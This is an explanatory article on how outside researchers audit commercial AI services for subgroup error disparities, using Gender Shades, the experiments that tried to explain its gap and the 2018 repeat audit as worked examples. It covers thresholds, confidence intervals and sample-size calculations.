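# How outsiders audit commercial AI services for subgroup failures

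## What an outside audit of an AI service is

An external audit of an AI service is a test by people who neither built the service nor answer to the vendor, the company that sells it. Academics, journalists and civil-rights groups have run such tests on commercial software that analyses faces, transcribes speech or ranks job applicants. They usually want to know whether the software makes more mistakes for some subgroups of people than for others, such as women or darker-skinned women. They rarely see the model, its code or its training data, but they can sign up like any other customer, submit material whose right answers they already know, and count the mistakes for each subgroup.

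Researchers use different terms for these audits. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "external" only for auditors hired by the audited organisation and "third-party" for independent outsiders. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, avoid "audit" for this kind of test because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles, and it typically covers procedures and paperwork as well as outputs. Their objection is reasonable, but "audit" is now the common term.

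### One query, three parties

Vendors sell many of these services through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. *Out of Context* (Lewicki, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how the customer's software sends the data in a request that names the function it needs, and the vendor then checks the customer's key and budget, runs the model and returns the result.

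Suppose an auditor sends photographs of two different women to Amazon's face-matching service. According to *Rekognition face matching*, a description of the service by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the software finds the face in each image, crops and straightens it, converts it into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. The service then returns a similarity score between 0 and 100, in this case 91.

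An auditor can't call that score right or wrong until someone decides whether it counts as a match. Amazon leaves that decision to the customer, who can have a person look at the pair or can set a threshold, the score above which the customer's software reports a match. AWS gives 95 as an example for checking identities and 80 for sorting photos and videos. The auditor would record that score as an error with a threshold of 80 but as a correct answer with a threshold of 95. Other functions return a label directly. AWS's *DetectFaces*, for example, returns a gender value with a confidence number, according to its reference page. The software may also fail to find a face at all, and the auditor has to decide how to count that. Barocas and colleagues warn that a test using only images in which the software has already found a face will miss any disparity in finding faces.

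In an outside audit, the auditor takes the place of a customer. Ordinary use involves three parties. The vendor trains the model. The customer, perhaps a bank, builds a product on it and chooses the camera, the threshold and what happens after a failed match. The person in front of the camera may never learn which vendor's model processed the picture. The EU's AI Act makes similar distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as one who develops an AI system and puts it on the market and a "deployer" as one who uses a system under its own authority, and it mentions "affected persons" separately. Lewicki and colleagues note that a customer who builds on a vendor's service can also be a provider, so the legal roles do not match the commercial ones exactly.

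### From housing tests to "carrier puppets"

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the audit method to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic organisations worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that the law did not yet forbid. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large in-person tests, in which people went through the process of looking for a home so that researchers could compare how agents and landlords treated them.

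Two human testers always differ in more than race, however carefully researchers match them. Partly for that reason, the field moved towards correspondence tests, in which researchers send equivalent résumés to real employers and vary only the name. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of "Emily" on some résumés and "Lakisha" on others. Researchers randomly assign which employer sees which name, so a difference in replies larger than chance would produce must come from the name or from what employers infer from it.

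Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method on internet platforms and described five designs. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. They are sceptical of this design even where a company agrees, because what a complex algorithm does depends on its input data. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask ordinary users what they saw, so the results have the weaknesses of surveys. In a scraping audit, they send repeated automated queries, through an API or as requests for web pages, and record the results. In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users with whatever traits the researcher wants to vary. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers pay people to play those users instead. Sandvig and colleagues considered this last design the most promising, largely because a paid human seemed less likely than a script to violate terms of service and American computer-crime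 law.

The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An algorithm audit usually targets one named company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected organised corporate resistance. Many algorithm audits are also not experiments, as Vecchione and colleagues point out, and this difference matters more for interpreting the results. An auditor who compares error rates on photographs of different people cannot change only a person's skin colour. If the service fails more often on the pictures of darker-skinned women, the higher failure rate is real for those pictures, but it might be partly due to the lighting or the ages of the people photographed. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations of this kind as exploratory.

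Tests of commercial APIs also fit the five designs awkwardly, because the auditor poses as a developer rather than as the person whose face or voice the software will analyze. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who studied how companies reacted to Gender Shades, an audit of three gender classifiers, named this role the "carrier puppet". A sock puppet imitates an end user and sees what that user sees, whereas a carrier puppet measures errors at an intermediate step, and the developer's product can then pass those errors on to the public.

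Testing the model directly means the auditor does not have to guess which part of an app went wrong, but it leaves out everything the customer adds. AWS expects error rates to differ between two products built on its face matching. Its example is one product that unlocks a smartphone with sharp, well-lit selfies and another that opens a building with a blurrier doorway camera. A customer might also have a clerk check every match, and the clerk might catch most of the errors or approve them. Hiring studies have the same limit, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" view. They cite a review of more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in employment, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview, where most of the studies had ended.

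How much an auditor can learn also depends on access, for which Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the usual terms:

- Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs, send them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the activity of some of a neural network's units.
- White-box access opens the full system, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to train it further.
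- Outside-the-box access means information about development and deployment, such as training data, documentation and the vendor's own test results.

Outsiders can run a test set on an AI service because doing so requires only black-box access. People disagree about how much more access outsiders should get.

### A service that is 94% accurate

In a hypothetical audit, a vendor's service decides whether two photographs show the same person, using a threshold of 80. An auditor collects 1,000 pairs of photographs, with each subgroup in the same proportion as among the service's users. In every subgroup, half the pairs show the same person and half show two different people. The service gets 940 pairs right.

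| Subgroup | Pairs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Darker-skinned men | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of pairs. The error gap is the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served subgroups, here 26 percentage points. Looking at one attribute at a time would have hidden much of this gap, because the error rate is 8.8% for all women and 18% for all darker-skinned people.

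Real services show the same pattern. Lewicki and colleagues tested four commercial age estimators on photographs and found no obvious differences by race. Microsoft's average error, for instance, was 5.2 to 5.9 years in each of four racial groups. When they split each group at age 60, Microsoft's average error was about 4 years for the younger people and 9 to 11 years for the older ones, and Amazon's reached 20 years for Asian people over 60.

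An error rate also combines two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system reports as positive, which here means pairs of different people declared the same. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. Suppose the 28 errors for darker-skinned women consist of 22 false positives among 50 different-person pairs, a rate of 44%, and 6 false negatives among 50 same-person pairs, a rate of 12%. At a bank's login, a false positive lets a stranger in and a false negative locks the account holder out. The error rate also depends on the proportion of same-person pairs. If 95% of login attempts came from genuine account holders, the same two rates would give an error rate of 13.6% for this subgroup, not 28%.

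Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Raising it from 80 to 95, for example, might cut false positives from 22 to 8 but increase false negatives from 6 to 15. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) that setting the threshold appropriately is always up to the end user. An auditor who poses as a developer must also choose a threshold, and the error gap depends on that choice as much as on the model.

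The count also depends on chance, and another 100 pairs would have produced a somewhat different count than 28. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that, over many repeated samples, such ranges would contain the true rate a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The Wilson method, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for medical systems, gives an interval of 20% to 37% for 28 errors in 100. For lighter-skinned men the interval is 1% to 4%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between the two error rates.

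The difference between 8% for darker-skinned men and 4% for lighter-skinned women is much less certain. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 9 times in 100, which is above the usual cut-off of 5. This does not show that the rates are equal. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating such a subgroup as unresolved and publishing the counts and intervals so readers can see why.

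More data would settle it, and an auditor can work out in advance how much. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that needs nothing beyond query access and a rough guess at the rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4% and 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and equal numbers from both subgroups, it gives:

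n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 / 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.5) / 0.04² ≈ 1,100 pairs

The first bracket reflects the two chosen risks. The second sums each subgroup's variance divided by its share of the sample, and the last term is the square of the difference the auditor hopes to detect. Halving that difference would roughly quadruple the number of pairs needed. Taking 58% of the pairs from the subgroup with the 8% rate, whose results vary more, lowers the total to about 1,070, slightly fewer than an equal split requires.

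Finer subgroups make all of this harder. Five age bands would turn the four subgroups into 20, with 50 pairs each on average. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for such analyses, lets users set a minimum subgroup size and ignores any subgroup smaller than that. More subgroups also require more tests. If the service had no disparities, 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. A correction for many comparisons sets a stricter standard for each test to reduce the combined risk. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.25% for each of 20. The result for darker-skinned women, 28% against 3.6% for everyone else, would easily meet that standard, but a smaller disparity might not, even if it were real.

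### Balanced and representative test sets

The 1,000 pairs in the table form a representative test set, in which each subgroup's share of the pairs matches its share of the users. The error rate on such a set, here 6%, is a direct estimate of the overall error. The set is poorly suited to measuring errors in small subgroups, because 800 of its 1,000 pairs are of lighter-skinned people.

A balanced test set contains enough examples of every subgroup to measure it, whatever its share of the population. For the same budget, the auditor could take 250 pairs from each of the four subgroups. At unchanged error rates, the service would make 5, 10, 20 and 70 errors, and the interval for darker-skinned women would narrow from 20–37% to 23–34%. The total would be 105 errors in 1,000, but it would be wrong to report that the service fails 10.5% of the time, because its users are not divided equally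 among the four subgroups.

Reweighting gets from one to the other. The auditor multiplies each subgroup's error rate by its share of the users and adds up the results:

0.40 × 2% + 0.40 × 4% + 0.10 × 8% + 0.10 × 28% = 6%

The weights can come from any population. If a customer's users are 40% darker-skinned women, 40% darker-skinned men, 10% lighter-skinned women and 10% lighter-skinned men, the same sum gives an error rate of 15%. The same model that is advertised as 94% accurate is therefore 85% accurate for this customer.

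Reweighting corrects only the proportions. If the test used studio portraits and the customer uses a doorway camera, the 28% itself may not hold for that customer. Singh and colleagues advise auditors to define the target population first and, where they cannot sample it at random, to draw conclusions about the population they did sample. An API has many customers, so its auditor has no single target population. Publishing the rates and counts for each subgroup is therefore more useful than publishing an overall figure, because each customer can apply its own weights.

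## Gender Shades: three gender classifiers tested on photographs of parliamentarians

A gender classifier takes a photograph of a face and returns the label "male" or "female". In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each sold one through an API, as part of a larger face analysis package. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, tested all three that April and May. She described the results in her master's thesis and then, with Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research, in the 2018 conference paper *Gender Shades*. The paper reported that the services mislabelled between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

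The photographs that researchers normally used contained too few darker-skinned women to measure this, so the work began with a new test set.

### Why existing test sets failed

Researchers compare face analysis systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of photographs with known answers. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard benchmark for face recognition, contained 13,233 pictures of celebrities. By one estimate, 77.5% of the pictures showed men and 83.5% showed White people. A system could fail on most darker-skinned women and still score well. The benchmark's creators also used face detection software to collect the pictures, so the benchmark excluded any face the software missed.

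The US government's IJB-A benchmark, released in 2015, included few darker-skinned women, although its creators wanted a geographically diverse set and did not use a face detector. In a thesis with the same title as the later paper, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini (2017) counted only 22 among the benchmark's 500 subjects, or 4.4%. That is too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If a service mislabelled 8 of the 22, the 95% interval for its true error rate would run from 20% to 57%. Adience, a benchmark of Flickr photographs for testing gender classifiers, had slightly more women than men, but 86% of its subjects had lighter skin.

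The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found in 2015 that gender classifiers did 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points worse on women than on men. But the study used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

### Six parliaments, 1,270 faces

Buolamwini needed photographs of women and men with a wide range of skin types, and she needed to collect them without intruding much on anyone's privacy. She chose members of parliament because they are public figures with known identities, and governments post their portraits online, often under permissive licences.

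Joy Buolamwini chose the countries from the Inter-Parliamentary Union's ranking of parliaments by their share of women. Rwanda came first, with 61.3%. Iceland, Sweden and Finland were also in the top ten and would supply lighter-skinned members. Senegal and South Africa were the next-highest African countries. She wrote a separate program to collect the portraits from each parliament's website. The resulting Pilot Parliaments Benchmark has 437 people from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland.

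This design produced four subgroups of useful size, but it made skin type almost coincide with continent. Only 19 of the 609 Europeans had darker skin, and all 91 lighter-skinned people in the African parliaments were South African. Comparing darker-skinned with lighter-skinned women therefore largely means comparing African with Nordic women, who may also differ in hairstyle, makeup and face shape. Because of this overlap, the benchmark is poorly suited to explaining a gap between subgroups, although it is balanced enough to measure one.

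Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories change from country to country and include people who look very different. Skin colour also affects the photograph, since default camera settings often expose lighter skin better. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Type I skin burns very easily and never tans, and type VI never burns. A dermatologist would normally use a questionnaire or an instrument, so a label from a photograph is only an estimate. For the thesis, one annotator without formal training assigned the types. For the paper, three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the photographs, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decisions. The number of darker-skinned women fell from 281 in the thesis to 271 in the paper.

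"Gender Shades" then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". After this merger, a labelling error of one type matters only if it crosses the boundary between III and IV. In the thesis's labels, 217 of the 1,270 people, or 17%, had one of those two types. Errors at the boundary could blur the results somewhat, but they are unlikely to have caused a gap of 20 or 30 points. A more serious limit is that the benchmark contains few people with medium skin. Only 54 had type IV, and 26 of those were women, so the results for "darker" women mostly describe women with types V and VI.

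The scale has other weaknesses. Three of its six types cover people whom others see as White, leaving three for most of the world. Buolamwini also found its descriptions a poor fit for people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) object that it only runs from light to dark and propose a measure with more than one dimension.

The auditors used the same two gender labels as the vendors and assigned them based on each parliamentarian's name, title and appearance. None of the vendors' documentation explained whether the software was meant to identify sex or gender identity. An "error" in this audit is therefore a mismatch between a service's label and the annotators' perception of a parliamentarian's gender, and the audit can't show how the services treated transgender or non-binary people.

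### The error rates

Buolamwini and Gebru reported these error rates for the full benchmark:

| Subgroup | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

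IBM had the largest gap in error rates, 34.4 percentage points. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of errors, depending on the service. IBM's error rates for all women (20.3%) and for all darker-skinned people (22.4%) were well below its rate for darker-skinned women.

Gender Shades included Face++, a Chinese vendor, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tend to work best on their own populations. The benchmark contained only African and Nordic parliamentarians, so the audit could not test whether Face++ did better on East Asian faces. Face++ made nearly all its mistakes on women, whatever their skin type.

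A different threshold might have moved some of those mistakes from women to men. The auditors could not check this, because Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label. IBM also returned a confidence score, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the vendors for fixing the threshold, because this prevented customers from choosing which kind of mistake to reduce.

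The thesis and the paper give different error rates for several subgroups, although both used the same benchmark. For lighter-skinned women, for example, Face++'s error rate is 9.9% in the thesis and 6.0% in the paper, and IBM's is 5.3% and 7.1%. The largest difference is in Microsoft's rate for darker-skinned men, which is 1.7% in the thesis and 6.0% in the paper. Undetected faces may partly explain this difference, because the thesis appears to count only faces that a service detected. Its percentages imply that Microsoft's service found no face in about 18 of the 315 photographs of men then labelled as darker-skinned, compared with at most one of 389 for lighter-skinned men, which would itself be a disparity. The paper's main text does not explain how such photographs were handled.

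People have often cited these results as evidence about face recognition, a different task that compares faces with each other. Gbekevi (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Gender Misclassification on Face Recognition Accuracy*, examined whether photographs that a gender classifier gets wrong also produce more false matches, and found that they generally did not. Finding out how well face recognition works for darker-skinned women requires testing it directly.

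### Chance and image quality

An online statistics text, *How well do the softwares do?*, reconstructs the error counts by assuming that each percentage came from a whole number of people. IBM's 34.7% corresponds to 94 errors among 271 darker-skinned women, with a 95% Wilson interval from 29% to just over 40%. The interval is 16% to 26% for Microsoft's 20.8% and 0% to 1% for its zero errors among 385 lighter-skinned men, so chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of this size.

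Some of the smaller differences in the table mean very little. IBM and Face++ did about equally badly on darker-skinned women, and 271 photographs are too few to tell them apart. Face++ had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker-skinned men, but its 0.8% error rate on lighter-skinned men amounts to only about three mistakes.

The intervals also rely on the assumption that the people tested are a random sample of the group in question, but these parliamentarians are not a random sample of any group. They are adults in official portraits, mostly facing the camera with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photographs, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

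Image quality was the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. The auditors therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and similar in resolution to the European ones, and the parliamentarians had a wide range of skin types.

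| South African subgroup | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The pattern holds within South Africa alone, which is good evidence against the idea that poor photography in some countries produced the whole gap. Microsoft's classifier made about 37 errors on South African women, all of them on darker-skinned women. If skin type had made no difference, that would happen by chance less than once in 500 times.

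The zeros for lighter-skinned women are much weaker evidence than they look. A service with a true error rate of 10% would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time (0.9²⁷ = 0.058), and the Wilson interval extends to 12%. Some common methods, such as the bootstrap, would hide this uncertainty completely. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed results, so if those contain no errors, neither will any of the new samples. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small groups. In South Africa, the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women could be considerably smaller than it appears in the table, though it is probably not zero.

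One remedy is to analyse the subgroups together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) fits a regression that uses the structure the subgroups share, and can give reliable estimates even for groups of fewer than 25. The other remedy is to collect more photographs. Buolamwini estimated that a global benchmark with 500 people in every combination of eight age groups, four skin types and two genders would need 32,000 people.

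### Two rows that seem to have changed places

The paper's main results table also seems to contain a labelling mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) for women is the share of women whom a service labels female. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of "female" labels that are correct. Buolamwini and Gebru define their error rate as 1 − PPV, so Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women would mean that 10.7% of its "female" labels were wrong.

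The numbers fit better if the service labelled 10.7% of women as male and 2.6% of men as female. The benchmark contains 567 women and 703 men, so (keeping the fractions, since the percentages are rounded):

Women labelled female: 567 × 0.893 = 506.3

Men labelled female: 703 × 0.026 = 18.3

Precision of the label "female": 506.3 / (506.3 + 18.3) = 96.5%

The 96.5% figure is in the table's TPR row. The PPV row has 89.3%, the share of women whom Microsoft's classifier labelled correctly.

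Microsoft's numbers alone do not quite settle the matter, because they also fit the printed labels to within about a point. Face++ is a better test. Its error rates of 21.3% for women and 0.7% for men imply a precision of 98.9% for the label "female", exactly the figure in the TPR row. If the row really showed true positive rates, 98.9% for women and 85.1% for men, Face++ would have mislabelled about 6 women and 105 men. That is 8.7% of the benchmark, but the table gives an overall error of 10.0%. Buolamwini's thesis supports the same reading, since she defined accuracy for women there as the share of women classified correctly and reported that Face++ labelled 21.4% of women as male.

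Gender Shades reports some false positive rates incorrectly. It gives Face++ a rate of 14.9% for women, more than 13 times the 1.1% it gives for men. But 14.9% is the share of Face++'s "male" labels that were wrong, and 1.1% is the share of its "female" labels that were wrong. Face++ labelled only 0.7% of men female. The error rates by subgroup don't have this problem. IBM's 34.7% is the share of darker-skinned women whom it labelled male.

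The Algorithmic Justice League, the advocacy group that Buolamwini founded, announced the release of the services' original responses in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Those responses would allow a full check. The group no longer distributes the photographs, many of which European privacy law now protects, so other researchers cannot rerun the test on the original set.

### What caused the gap?

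Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the vendors' training data. Hairstyle was an obvious candidate, because a model that has learned to associate short hair with men will make more mistakes in a country where many women have short hair. They did not claim that skin colour itself caused the errors.

Buolamwini's thesis contains some evidence that a subgroup's share of the training data does not fully explain its error rate. She also tested an open-source classifier from the Adience project. Lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men each made up more than 40% of the Adience photographs, yet the classifier mislabelled 31.3% of the lighter-skinned women in her benchmark and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men.

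Two later studies tried to isolate the cause by experiment. Most of the researchers on one worked at IBM, and all of those on the other were affiliated with Amazon's cloud division. Both companies sold face analysis.

### Recoloured photographs

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, changed only the skin colour in photographs of real people. Because of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark's terms of use, they assembled their own version, with 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments, and sorted the faces by hand into light and dark skin. They tested IBM's updated service as of August 2018. It mislabelled 17.5% of the 212 darker-skinned women and 1.5% of the 296 lighter-skinned women.

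To change skin colour, the researchers stored each image in a format that separates brightness from colour. Light and dark skin in the portraits differed almost entirely in brightness. Their simpler method found the most common brightness among the skin pixels and shifted the brightness values by a fixed amount. A slower method, optimal transport, gave more realistic pictures by changing each image as little as possible while matching its whole distribution of skin brightness to a chosen target. IBM's service returned a score between 0 and 1 for "male", with 0.5 as the dividing line, so the researchers could also see changes too small to alter the label.

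With the simpler method, lightening the skin of the darker-skinned women changed the scores of 86.6% of them by no more than 0.1, and the average change was indistinguishable from zero. Darkening the skin of the lighter-skinned women had even less effect. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect on the IBM classifier's decisions.

This summary is fair for the simpler method but more doubtful for the more realistic one. With the latter, the 95% interval for the average change among darker-skinned women was −0.071 to −0.003, which excludes zero. Nine of the 212 women received the correct label only after lightening. The service had mislabelled 33 to 37 of them before lightening (the paper's figures differ), so lightening corrected about a quarter of the errors. The researchers do not report how many women were labelled correctly before lightening and incorrectly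 after it, so the net effect may well be smaller.

IBM's 2018 version gave almost every darker-skinned woman a score close to 0 or close to 1, so a moderate change of threshold would have corrected few of its errors on this group. The same may not be true of the services in the original audit.

Brightening a finished photograph also differs from photographing someone with lighter skin, because editing cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record in an underexposed dark face. The experiment tested the effect of skin colour in the image, so poor exposure of darker skin could still have contributed to the gap. Muthukumar (2019), in *Color Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy From Face Images*, repeated the method on an open-source classifier and more cautiously called the results "initial evidence" that skin type alone did not drive the gap.

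The IBM-led team also looked at hair length, because most of the darker-skinned women whom the service mislabelled had short hair. By their count, 72% of the darker-skinned women and 46% of the lighter-skinned women were short-haired. The service's accuracy varied as follows:

| Hair | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

Reweighting shows how much of the gap comes from the different mix of hairstyles. At their own mix, darker-skinned women have an accuracy of 80% and lighter-skinned women 95%. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, as among the lighter-skinned women, their accuracy would be:

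0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% = 84%

The difference in hair length therefore accounts for about 4 of the 15 points. This estimate is rough because the table implies somewhat lower accuracies than the team reports elsewhere. But accuracy was lower for darker-skinned women at both hair lengths.

The team also removed hair from the pictures by cropping them tightly around the face. IBM's classifier could not be tested on these pictures, so they trained new classifiers. One used features from IBM's software and was right for 66% of darker-skinned women, 81% of lighter-skinned women and more than 90% of men in both groups. Classifiers that used features from another neural network also had a gap. A gap can therefore appear without hair in the pictures, but these results don't establish how much IBM's commercial service relied on hair.

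Finally, the researchers searched for the smallest part of a picture that was enough on its own to produce the same label. For women it tended to be the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. They suspected that the software had learned from photographs of celebrities to associate makeup with women. This idea is only lightly supported, because they ran the analysis on another classifier that they had trained themselves and did not add or remove makeup to see whether the labels changed.

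### Synthetic faces

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, replaced photographs of real people with realistic faces generated by a neural network. Human annotators rated 5,000 of the generated faces for attributes such as skin colour, hair length, age and gender. The researchers used these ratings to work out how to adjust the network's input to change one attribute while keeping the others roughly the same. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so they had to correct for this.

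They then generated 1,000 sets of eight related faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated all 8,000 images again, and the researchers used these ratings as the correct answers, rather than the attributes they had intended each face to have. They discarded images that looked fake or ambiguous or that showed children or teenagers, and kept 5,335. The whole study needed about 520,000 ratings, which took some ten hours to collect and cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

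Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers of their own instead of testing commercial services, partly because other researchers could reproduce them, whereas a vendor may change its service at any time. On a re-creation of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the synthetic faces, changing the skin tone made no consistent difference, but error rates were higher for women with short hair than for women with longer hair. In a regression on all the attributes together, gender, facial hair, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, and skin tone had a negligible one.

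Their explanation is that hair length, skin colour and gender are correlated in the parliamentary portraits. Almost none of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, they write, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will appear to have a problem with darker-skinned women.

This would be more convincing if the synthetic faces differed in only one respect at a time. The researchers found that the generator often added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair, and tended to add earrings when they turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. The earrings are the more serious problem because they could have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women, the group in question. The annotators had not rated earrings, so the regression could not correct for them.

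The generator was also trained on mostly White faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it tended to produce White-looking faces and that they could not tell which faces it was unable to produce. A dark-skinned face from such a generator may resemble a White person's face with darker skin. If the real services performed worse on facial features that are more common among African women, this test could easily miss it. A later study, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), extended the approach to pairs of faces, with 10,200 synthetic faces and 555,000 human annotations, but it also used public models rather than commercial ones.

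Both experiments found that skin colour alone had little effect on the classifiers they tested, but the teams reached different conclusions about hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues, the Amazon-affiliated team, consider it a main reason for the apparent skin-colour gap. Muthukumar and colleagues, the IBM-led team, found a gap at both hair lengths and in faces without hair. Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams defined short hair. In portraits from the same parliaments, Muthukumar's team classed 46% of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired, while Balakrishnan's team found almost none. One team may have counted a chin-length bob as short, for example, and the other only a cropped head.

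The answer affects how to fix a classifier. More photographs of darker-skinned women might help little if the real problem is short hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, while Muthukumar and colleagues suggest varying the training data by ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status. Neither team could examine the 2017 models, and all three vendors had released new versions by the time the teams published.

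The cause of an error matters less to the people a service mislabels. A lender's model that never receives an applicant's race can still disadvantage a racial group by using postcodes. Buolamwini argued that features in a photograph can act as proxies in the same way. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than others. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that tests on real photographs give useful information about disparate impact in the population tested. Even if hairstyles and face shapes explain every error, the services mislabelled between a fifth and a third of the darker-skinned women in these parliaments.

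## The 2018 repeat audit and the dispute over confidence thresholds

Buolamwini and Gebru gave the three vendors about seven weeks' notice before naming them in public. Security researchers follow a similar routine, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) proposed the same routine for biased AI services, based on Gender Shades, and retested the vendors to see what had changed.

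On 19 December 2017, or 22 December according to the project's website, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received a version of the paper that named no companies. The New York Times published the results with the companies' names on 9 February 2018. Two weeks later, Buolamwini presented the results at a conference, along with IBM's own test of a new version of its service. Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once puts pressure on all of them, because if one reacts, the others risk looking worse.

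IBM replied in detail and included its own test results. Microsoft replied with a short statement that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018, as Buolamwini and Gebru noted on the project's website.

### The retest

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same parliamentary portraits through the three vendors' current services. They added Amazon, because police were using its face recognition, and Kairos, a small company whose chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

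| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 22.50 points | 6.6% |
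| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 points | 8.7% |

Microsoft had nearly closed its error gap, and IBM had halved its own. Amazon's service mislabelled 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women (31%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 37%) and none of the lighter-skinned men. In August 2018, Amazon was therefore selling a classifier about as poor for darker-skinned women as those IBM and Face++ had sold a year earlier.

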